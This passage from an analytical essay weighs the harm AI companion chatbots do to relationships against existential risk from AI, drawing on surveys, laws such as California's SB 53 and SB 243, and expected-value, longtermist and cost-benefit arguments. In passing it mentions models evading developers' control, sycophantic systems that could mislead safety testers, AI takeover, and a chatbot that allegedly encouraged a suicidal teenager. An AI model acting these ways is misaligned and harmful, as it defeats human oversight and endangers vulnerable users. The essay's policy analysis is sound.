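Pollsters have asked Americans about both risks, though usually in separate surveys. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Half thought increased use of AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% thought it would make them better. A quarter expected no difference, and most of the rest weren't sure.

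Young adults were more pessimistic, with 58% of those under 30 expecting relationships to suffer, compared with 40% of people aged 65 and over. Young adults also use AI more, so unfamiliarity with it can't fully explain the pessimism. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) found similar pessimism among Americans who use AI every day. Of these, 53% thought AI would make people worse at forming relationships, and 12% thought it would make them better.

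These answers are predictions, and people seem to predict more damage to others than they have noticed in themselves. In Verasight's survey, only 16% said chatbots had worsened their own sense of social connection. The Pew question also covers AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of fake dating profiles or colleagues who send AI-written emails.

Pew also asked people to explain their fears in their own words. Kennedy and colleagues found that, of the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections and 17% mentioned difficulty controlling AI, or about 15% and 10% of all adults.

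The categories are too broad to show that respondents worry more about relationships than about extinction. The erosion category includes people who fear that AI will make us lazy or bad at thinking, and both respondents quoted under it talk about character or learning rather than friendship. The man quoted on control fears that society will regulate AI too slowly, and he doesn't mention extinction.

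Fear of extinction is common too, but it doesn't seem to take up much of people's attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% thought it likely and included AI.

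Perhaps many of the 27% didn't fully mean their answer. Either way, if so few voters give AI of any kind much attention, extinction risk can't have drawn much public attention away from AI companions. The cost of living probably draws far more attention from both risks than either draws from the other.

Similarly, a YouGov survey about technology in general found that 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 79% were concerned about technology's effects on children's development and 84% about misinformation. AI researchers' main worries also vary. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that in the survey where 3% named existential risk as their main worry, only 11% named malicious use, one of the most common answers.

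If one concern about AI crowds out the others, it may be unemployment. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that worry about losing jobs to AI was still rising in June 2026.

### Two California laws, two weeks apart

Survey respondents can worry about many risks at once, but legislators have limited time, so lawmaking is a better place to look for crowding out. In the autumn of 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from AI, and SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, two weeks apart. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

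| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 13 October 2025 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Companies that offer companion chatbots to people in California |
| Harms targeted | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content for minors, and users mistaking a chatbot for a person |
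| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | Tell users they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise; follow a published protocol when users express suicidal thoughts; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
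| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker advertises it, it could cover a general assistant like ChatGPT.

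California's legislature passed SB 243 and SB 53 in the same session, so neither concern kept the other off the agenda. But California is only one state, and it is unusual in having full-time legislators and many of the leading AI companies. SB 243 might also have been stronger if legislators had spent no time on SB 53.

What happened to stronger proposals suggests another explanation for the law's modesty. Legislators removed a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. He feared that the bill could amount to a complete ban for minors. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that was likewise tougher than SB 53. According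 to Swoboda and colleagues, he worried that it would burden California's companies and hinder innovation.

On both companions and catastrophic risk, Newsom vetoed a strict bill and signed a milder one. Reluctance to restrict a popular product seems to have been the main obstacle to stricter rules on companions, and supporters of stricter rules on catastrophic risk met much the same reluctance.

SB 243 also does little about relationships. It mostly addresses the dangers in the lawsuits, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager. Only the break reminders have much to do with chatbots displacing human relationships, and a boy who has talked to a chatbot for three hours may well ignore them. Kunze wanted a minimum age of 18 and proof of safety before sale, but the law requires neither. SB 53 is also modest compared with the fear that inspired it. It covers models that evade their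 developers' control, but it mainly makes companies disclose their plans rather than meet a safety standard.

### New York, China and Washington

New York has also acted on both risks. Since November 2025 it has required companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users of every age that they are not talking to a human, at least every three hours in a long conversation. The following month its governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act includes both kinds of rule in one law. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

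China has addressed relationships more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services came into force in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 told companies not to make replacing social interaction or creating dependence a design goal. It also proposed reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and having a person take over when a user talks explicitly about suicide. The ban on designing a product to replace social interaction comes close to putting the worry about displacement into law, but it could be hard to enforce because a company can sincerely say that it only wanted to make an enjoyable chatbot. While China was preparing these rules, it also discussed loss of control over AI in an official but non-binding safety framework from September 2025.

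In the United States Congress, the same two senators have worked on both risks. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to federal testing for dangers including loss of control. A month later they introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Introducing a bill takes much less work than passing one, so the two bills don't show that Congress has time for both issues. They are still some evidence that concern about extinction doesn't make politicians indifferent to the harms of companions.

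Federal regulators and state lawyers have acted without new statutes. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In October 2026 eight states brought lawsuits against OpenAI that touch on both emotional dependence and autonomous agents. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's summary that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The states' lawsuits illustrate this, since the same lawyers can use evidence that a company was careless with agents to support their case about chatbots.

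### Where the two still compete

Some resources are limited, and the clearest example is the agenda of an international meeting, where time spent on one subject leaves less for the rest. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organisers argued that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with those problems.

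The evidence on funding is more reassuring, though thin. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that public interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, held steady or grew.

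Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before extinction became a popular subject. More importantly, these grants were not for research on AI companions. Nobody seems to publish how much funders spend on that research, so there is no good way to tell whether work on existential risk has reduced that spending.

Skilled staff may be the scarcest resource. A psychologist who knows how to measure loneliness could often contribute little to a team that tries to keep AI agents under control, so moving money away from that team would not produce many more good trials of companions. Competition is stronger where both subjects need the same skills. Kirk's trial, for example, used steering vectors, which researchers also use to study whether models are deceptive. Several of Kirk's team worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which the British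 government founded mainly to study severe risks from advanced AI. The trial took months that they could otherwise have spent on agents. But without concern about those severe risks, the institute might not have existed and the trial might not have happened.

Price accepts that time and money are finite but argues that this is a reason to plan work on short-term and long-term risks together. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, go further and argue that solving present problems could help prevent extinction. Flattery is a plausible example, because a chatbot that tells a husband he was right in every quarrel has learned to please people rather than inform them, and a system with the same tendency could mislead its safety testers. The overlap has limits, since some measures, such as break reminders for chatbot users or better computer security against hacking agents, address only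 one of the two risks.

Legislators may also have to trade one kind of law for the other. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a federal law that would override many state rules on AI but spare those protecting children. The parts of SB 243 that protect minors would have a good claim to that exemption, but SB 53 would not. If Congress bargains along those lines, it is more likely to give up the laws on catastrophic risk than those protecting children.

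## Ways to weigh a measured harm against an uncertain catastrophe

When the two causes compete for funding, a foundation with $10 million to spend might have to choose between a long trial of AI companions and research on controlling AI agents. To choose, its staff need some way to compare a harm that researchers have begun to measure with a catastrophe that may never happen.

The usual method is to compare expected values. You multiply the value of each possible result of an action by its probability, then add up the answers. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives, so by this standard it is better than saving five people for certain. The foundation's staff can use this method without knowing whether a catastrophe will happen, but they have to estimate how bad it would be and how much their money would change its probability.

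### A worked example

Comparing damaged friendships with lost lives requires a common unit. One candidate is the WELLBY, which the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person for one year. A woman who rates her life at 7 instead of 6 for three years gains three WELLBYs.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 300 million people use AI companions, and 5% of them are 0.2 points less satisfied with life for a year as a result. Life satisfaction scores usually have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so this loss would be about as large, relative to the spread of scores, as the change in loneliness in Zhao's deactivation trial. The total is

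15 million people × 0.2 points × 1 year = 3 million WELLBYs

Suppose also that the 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that each year is worth 5 points more to them than being dead. Extinction would then cost them

8 billion people × 5 points × 40 years = 1.6 trillion WELLBYs

An action that reduced the harm from companions by 10% would save 300,000 WELLBYs. If extinction means a loss of 1.6 trillion WELLBYs, lowering its chance by about 1 in 5 million would do the same amount of good. If both actions cost the same, the foundation should choose the work on extinction whenever it expects that work to lower the chance by more than this.

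The result changes if people lose social capacities permanently. Suppose a billion people, many of whom grew up with AI companions, are each 0.5 points less satisfied with their lives for 40 years. They lose 20 billion WELLBYs, and preventing 10% of that loss does as much good as lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 800.

| Assumed harm from companions | Total loss in WELLBYs | Reduction in the chance of extinction that equals a 10% cut |
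|---|---|---|
| 15 million people lose 0.2 points for 1 year | 3 million | About 1 in 5 million |
| 15 million people lose 0.2 points for 40 years | 120 million | About 1 in 130,000 |
| 1 billion people lose 0.5 points for 40 years | 20 billion | 1 in 800 |

The middle row shows the effect of duration alone, which is a factor of 40. The rest of the gap comes from assuming that the harm is larger and affects more people. Those assumptions fit a lasting harm better than a temporary one, since a loss that people never recover from can accumulate as each new age group grows up with AI companions.

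### Whether the loss lasts and whether anyone can lower the risk

The trials were too short to show which row is closest to the truth. The limited evidence on adults, mainly from Zhao's trial and Folk and Dunn's survey, suggests it is one near the top of the table. There is hardly any evidence on children, and WELLBYs suit them badly. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics notes that the unit was developed for adults and that there has been no equivalent for children.

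The bottom row also treats the lasting loss as certain. To calculate its expected value, we multiply it by its probability, as we do for extinction. At a 10% probability, the figure of 1 in 800 becomes 1 in 8,000, and at 1% it becomes 1 in 80,000.

The other unknown is how far anyone can lower the chance of extinction. A 10% risk that nobody can reduce gives the foundation no reason to spend money on it. The size of the risk also limits what an action can achieve. To lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 800 (0.125 percentage points), people would have to remove 1/240 of the risk if it is 30%, 1/80 if it is 10%, and nearly a third if it is 0.4%, roughly the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022. A large research programme might remove 1/80 of the risk, but removing a third would be a remarkable achievement.

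The comparison depends much less on the forecasts if the loss is temporary. Even if the risk of extinction is only 0.4%, removing about one part in 21,000 of that risk would match the benefit of preventing the loss. So if companions do modest and temporary harm, expected value favours putting extinction first on almost any forecast, unless the work on it is practically useless. Relationships come first only if a large and lasting loss is fairly likely and extinction is either very unlikely or very hard to prevent.

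Other assumptions matter less. If a life rated 2 out of 10 is no better than being dead, as some people would say, each year of an average life might be worth 3 points instead of 5. That would make the figures in the last column less than twice as large, while moving from the top row to the bottom makes them more than 6,000 times as large.

### Adding future generations

The example counts only people alive today. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, would also count everyone who will never be born if humanity dies out. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more on very conservative assumptions. If each of them lived 80 years at 5 points, the loss from extinction would be 25,000 times as large as in the example. Reducing even the lasting loss by 10% would then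 do no more good than lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 20 million.

However, AI companions would also harm future generations if the loss of social capacities were permanent. Suppose one person in eight, in every generation from now on, is 0.5 points less satisfied with a life otherwise worth 5. The total loss would be an eightieth of the loss from extinction, no matter how long humanity lasted, because the number of future people cancels out. Reducing the loss from companions by 10% would again equal lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 800.

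Longtermism favours preventing whichever harm is permanent, and extinction is permanent. To put relationships first, a longtermist would have to argue that people would never relearn how to be friends, even with centuries to notice the problem and change their technology. This is hard to believe, given how much customs of marriage and friendship have changed in the past few hundred years.

### How long a future there is to save

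Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as present ones. He still denies that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, published in 2023, he begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each one. The expected value of the future is then

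*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity would last only another four centuries on average, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose people halve the risk for this century only. If the risk was 20%, the chance of surviving the century rises by 10 percentage points. Surviving means five centuries of life on average, including this one, so the expected gain is half a century. If the risk was 2%, the chance of surviving rises by only one point, but surviving means 50 centuries on average, so the expected gain is again half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add no more than one century of human life on average.

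This is awkward for anyone who thinks both that existential risk is very high and that the far future makes reducing it overwhelmingly important. The best reply is that we live in a "time of perils", meaning that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next century or two. Thorstad agrees that this would make a large difference. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of life. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. He compares this to having a 20% chance of dying every day. You should do all you can to survive if the danger will pass after the weekend, but if it will last all year, you will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time you have.

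Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far, because the technologies that make this century dangerous will become more powerful. But he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This gap makes his argument less convincing for AI than for nuclear war, although an authority with that much power could itself be a permanent catastrophe.

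In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad shows that other dangers reduce the value of preventing any one of them, because people saved from an AI takeover, for example, might be killed by a pandemic a century later. He applies this to a published estimate that, on its most favourable assumptions, a $250 billion programme against biological threats would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. When he added an overall existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100, so the programme might be no more cost-effective than distributing mosquito nets.

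He also objects to a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who assumed that the future could hold 10¹⁶ people and concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is harder to achieve than it sounds because it refers to the risk over the next billion years. To have even that small a chance of surviving so long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries, which nobody alive today can arrange.

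Thorstad's criticisms greatly weaken the longtermist case, but they don't bring the value of preventing extinction below the worked example's starting point, which counts only people already alive. A century of life for 8 billion people at 5 points is worth 4 trillion WELLBYs. At a risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five times that, or 20 trillion, compared with the 1.6 trillion that people already alive would lose. Reducing the lasting loss from companions by 10% would then be worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, which is far more than the 1 in 20 million in the longtermist case but less than the 1 in 800 at the starting point.

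### Probabilities too small to check

Expected value reasoning leads to strange conclusions when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad's article, mentions an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. If so, an action with one chance in 10⁴⁰ of securing that future would be worth a trillion lives in expectation. A philanthropist who followed this calculation would choose that action over saving everyone on Earth for certain, which most people would consider a mistake.

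A risk can be worth reducing even when its probability is small. The chance of dying on a short car journey is well below one in a million, but it is still sensible to wear a seat belt, and researchers know from crash records that seat belts help. Nobody can check whether a grant for AI safety lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 5 million rather than 1 in 5 billion. The grant might even have raised the chance, for example by producing a technique that helped companies build more capable systems sooner.

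One response is to ignore any probability below a certain level, but this also causes problems. If a million small projects each lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 5 million, together they could lower it by as much as 20 percentage points, yet under this rule nobody would fund any of them. A better response is to ask for evidence on the steps that people can check, such as whether a new monitoring method catches agents that misbehave in tests. This gives the foundation a good reason to reject a vague proposal supported only by how large the future could be, without rejecting the whole field, which could plausibly change the risk by far more than 1 in 5 million.

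### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) argues that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no weight to future generations. It uses the same sort of analysis that officials apply to road safety.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for a catastrophe from AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% for the century and 1.85% for a single decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

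Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that would cost the United States less than $400 billion and, they think, lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value those lives at $646 billion, using the Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death, $7 million, and discounting by 7% a year because the benefit comes later than the cost. Americans who are already alive would receive about $517 billion of this, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the programme's cost.

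The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This claim is plausible but unproven, though they consider 0.5 points more likely. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would stop being worthwhile if the true figure were below about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics. They allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and don't estimate how much that part would achieve by itself. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on existential risk, though he and Thornley state their assumptions clearly enough for a sceptic to change them.

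If they are right, $400 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000. This is close to the 1 in 800 in the worked example, so a programme that cost the same would be a serious competitor for the money if it prevented a tenth of a lasting loss of social capacities, but not if it prevented a tenth of the temporary loss.

Shulman and Thornley chose this approach partly because longtermism would justify sacrifices that voters would not accept for long. A government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation.

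Under cost-benefit analysis, governments also don't have to decide which danger comes first, because they can fund everything whose benefits exceed its costs. British officials can apply this test to companions using the WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year. The Centre for Economic Performance reports that Treasury guidance values a WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices. If a million British users each lost 0.2 points for a year, the loss would be worth about £3.2 billion, and a rule that prevented a tenth of that loss would be worth up to £320 million a year. Officials would have to subtract the rule's costs to companies and to the users whom companions help. This method supports working on both problems, as long as the budget can grow to cover every programme that passes the test.

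### Whether small losses add up

Every calculation so far adds up benefits to different people. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes the underlying assumption that every person counts equally and so does every point on the scale. In the worked example, one death is a loss of 200 WELLBYs. A thousand people who are each 0.2 points less satisfied for a year also lose 200 in total, so the method treats their mild disappointment as equally bad.

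Many philosophers think it is a mistake to add up small harms to many people and let the total outweigh a grave harm to one. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a bystander who sees an unconscious man lying on a railway line. She can stop the train, which will make the passengers late, or let it kill him. It seems clear that she should stop it, however many passengers there are. One explanation is that nobody experiences the sum of the delays. Each passenger can complain only about being a little late, and no such complaint is nearly as strong as the man's. Some philosophers still allow adding up complaints that are close in strength, so that saving ten people from paralysis could come before saving one from death.

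Curran uses this view against work on catastrophes, though it might seem to favour putting extinction first, since losing 0.2 points is trivial compared with dying. She imagines a philanthropist who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research. The research would lower the risk of a fatal AI disaster in a country of 100 million people from 1 in a million to 5 in 10 million. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but each citizen would gain only a 1 in 2 million chance of avoiding death, while each patient would gain almost certain survival. If the philanthropist can't add up the citizens' tiny claims, he should pay for the treatment.

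The same reasoning applies to the worked example. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 5 million is worth about 0.00004 WELLBYs to each person alive. A user who avoids losing 0.2 points for a year gains about 5,000 times as much, so her claim is stronger. But if the chance falls by 1 in 1,000, everyone alive gains 0.2 WELLBYs, as much as she does. Refusing to add up small claims therefore favours relationships over any single project that barely changes the risk of extinction, but not over a large programme that changes it noticeably. Curran directs her argument at work on behalf of people in the distant future, and she doesn't deny that people alive today have selfish reasons to avoid extinction.

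### People harmed now

Curran also considers the claims of whoever will turn out to be harmed, even if nobody can name them yet. If millions of people take a faulty drug that kills a few of them, someone will almost certainly die who could have been saved, and that person has a strong claim. The risk of an AI catastrophe is different if either everyone dies or no one does, because slightly reducing the probability would most likely save nobody.

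A chatbot that encourages suicidal users resembles the faulty drug. If it does so even rarely, somebody among its tens of millions of users will probably die because of it, so the case for safeguards is strong even though the average harm may be tiny. This argument is much weaker for the harm the priority claim is about, because a man who finds his friends slightly less satisfying than his chatbot has a real complaint, but a far smaller one than someone who would have died.

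People already harmed may also have a special claim on whoever harmed them. Thorstad lists this among the possible objections to longtermism, since a duty to repair past wrongs could come before a duty to benefit people in the far future. If the Raines are right that ChatGPT helped to cause their son's death, OpenAI owes them something, even if its money would do more good elsewhere. But that duty is OpenAI's, so a foundation that had nothing to do with Adam's death can still ask where its money would do the most good.

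Victims' claims aren't stronger just because we can name the victims. People give more readily to a child whose photograph they have seen, but the people an AI catastrophe would kill also have names, and they include today's teenagers. Companions also help identifiable people. The woman who told Kunze's company that Kuki had quelled her suicidal thoughts would have a claim against a rule that took the chatbot away.

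### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare causes by their scale, how neglected they are and how tractable they are, meaning how easily extra effort makes progress. These can be multiplied together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last term measures how neglected a field is. An extra dollar usually achieves more when few people work in the field, because nobody has yet done the easiest and most useful things.

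Suppose, purely for illustration, that funders spend $5 million a year on research into AI companions and $500 million on existential risk from AI. An extra million dollars would increase the first budget by 20% and the second by 0.2%, so companion research is 100 times as neglected. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the expected loss to people now alive is 160 billion WELLBYs. That is over 50,000 times the temporary loss from companions, far more than the difference in neglect could offset. But it is only eight times the lasting loss, so companion research would take priority if that loss were certain and both problems were equally tractable.

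There don't seem to be real figures for spending on the harms of AI companions. Thorstad notes that one group, the Future of Life Institute, received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. That risk is therefore less neglected than it used to be, although the sum is small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. A problem can also be neglected because it is small.

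The harm from AI companions is probably more tractable than existential risk. Kirk's team changed how attached people became by adjusting a chatbot's warmth, and Li's team made students less lonely by pairing them up. A month-long experiment can't show whether an intervention has made human extinction less likely.

Some effective altruists still consider harm from AI companions a very low priority. *AI romantic partners will harm society*, the 2023 post behind the argument about birth rates, predicted with about 75% confidence that unregulated AI partners would harm society as much as social media. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that social media was barely a problem compared with other causes. Even if it did cause anxiety and depression, the reader thought, it would be a very low priority next to neglected diseases. It would also be a far smaller problem than those involving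 digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences, provided that such minds matter as much as people and that future lives count in full.

The comparison with digital minds depends on two large assumptions, and the post's author replied that this comparison would make most causes look trivial, including those effective altruists already support. The comparison with disease is harder to dismiss. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on mosquito nets saves a life. If the person saved lives another 50 years at 5 points, each WELLBY costs $20. A campaign that saved 300,000 WELLBYs by reducing the temporary harm from companions would have to cost less than $6 million to do better than the nets.

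Doubts about extinction don't automatically strengthen the case for addressing AI companions' harm to relationships. Thorstad argues that if AI takeover is less likely than people think, addressing poverty, global health and climate change becomes more attractive, as does addressing AI's immediate harms. Someone arguing that harm to relationships outranks existential risk has to compare only those two, but to decide where to give money, they would also have to compare it with other causes.

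### Mistakes that people can correct

Irreversible harm is usually more urgent to prevent, because people can respond to reversible harm later. By this test extinction comes first, since nobody would be left to respond. Some harm from AI companions is also irreversible. A suicide can't be undone, and a boy who spends his teenage years with a chatbot can't get them back, even if he makes friends at 25. But a society in which many people had become worse at friendship could still recover.

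*AI romantic partners will harm society* makes a different argument about reversibility, that the products themselves will become hard to remove. Once millions of people are in love with the AI partners on a platform, a government can't simply shut it down. GPT-4o's defenders kept it available for six more months, which lends this some support, though OpenAI eventually withdrew the model. If the argument is right, governments should regulate companions early, even if extinction is the greater danger, because the same rule will be harder to pass in ten years. A rule that proved too strict could be repealed, but until then lonely people would go without something that might have helped them.

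People can also learn from experience with companions in a way they can't with extinction. If California's break reminders don't work, legislators can see how other states' rules turn out and try something else. With extinction, people can learn only from lesser incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and they have to prevent the catastrophe itself on the first try. This is a reason to start work on preventing extinction before there is proof that the work is needed, and also to fund research on companions, which produces answers people can use.

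Learning can be slow, however. The same post points out that social media had been widely adopted for about ten years before its harm to young people became apparent. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable if the harm is temporary, but very dangerous if the harm is permanent.

A trial that followed young people for several years could help settle which it is. It might cost a few million dollars, a small fraction of the $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute. In the worked example, the answer could move the point at which the two causes are equally good from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 800. Even a foundation that currently puts preventing extinction first would have good reason to pay for the trial, because the result could change how it should spend the rest of its money.
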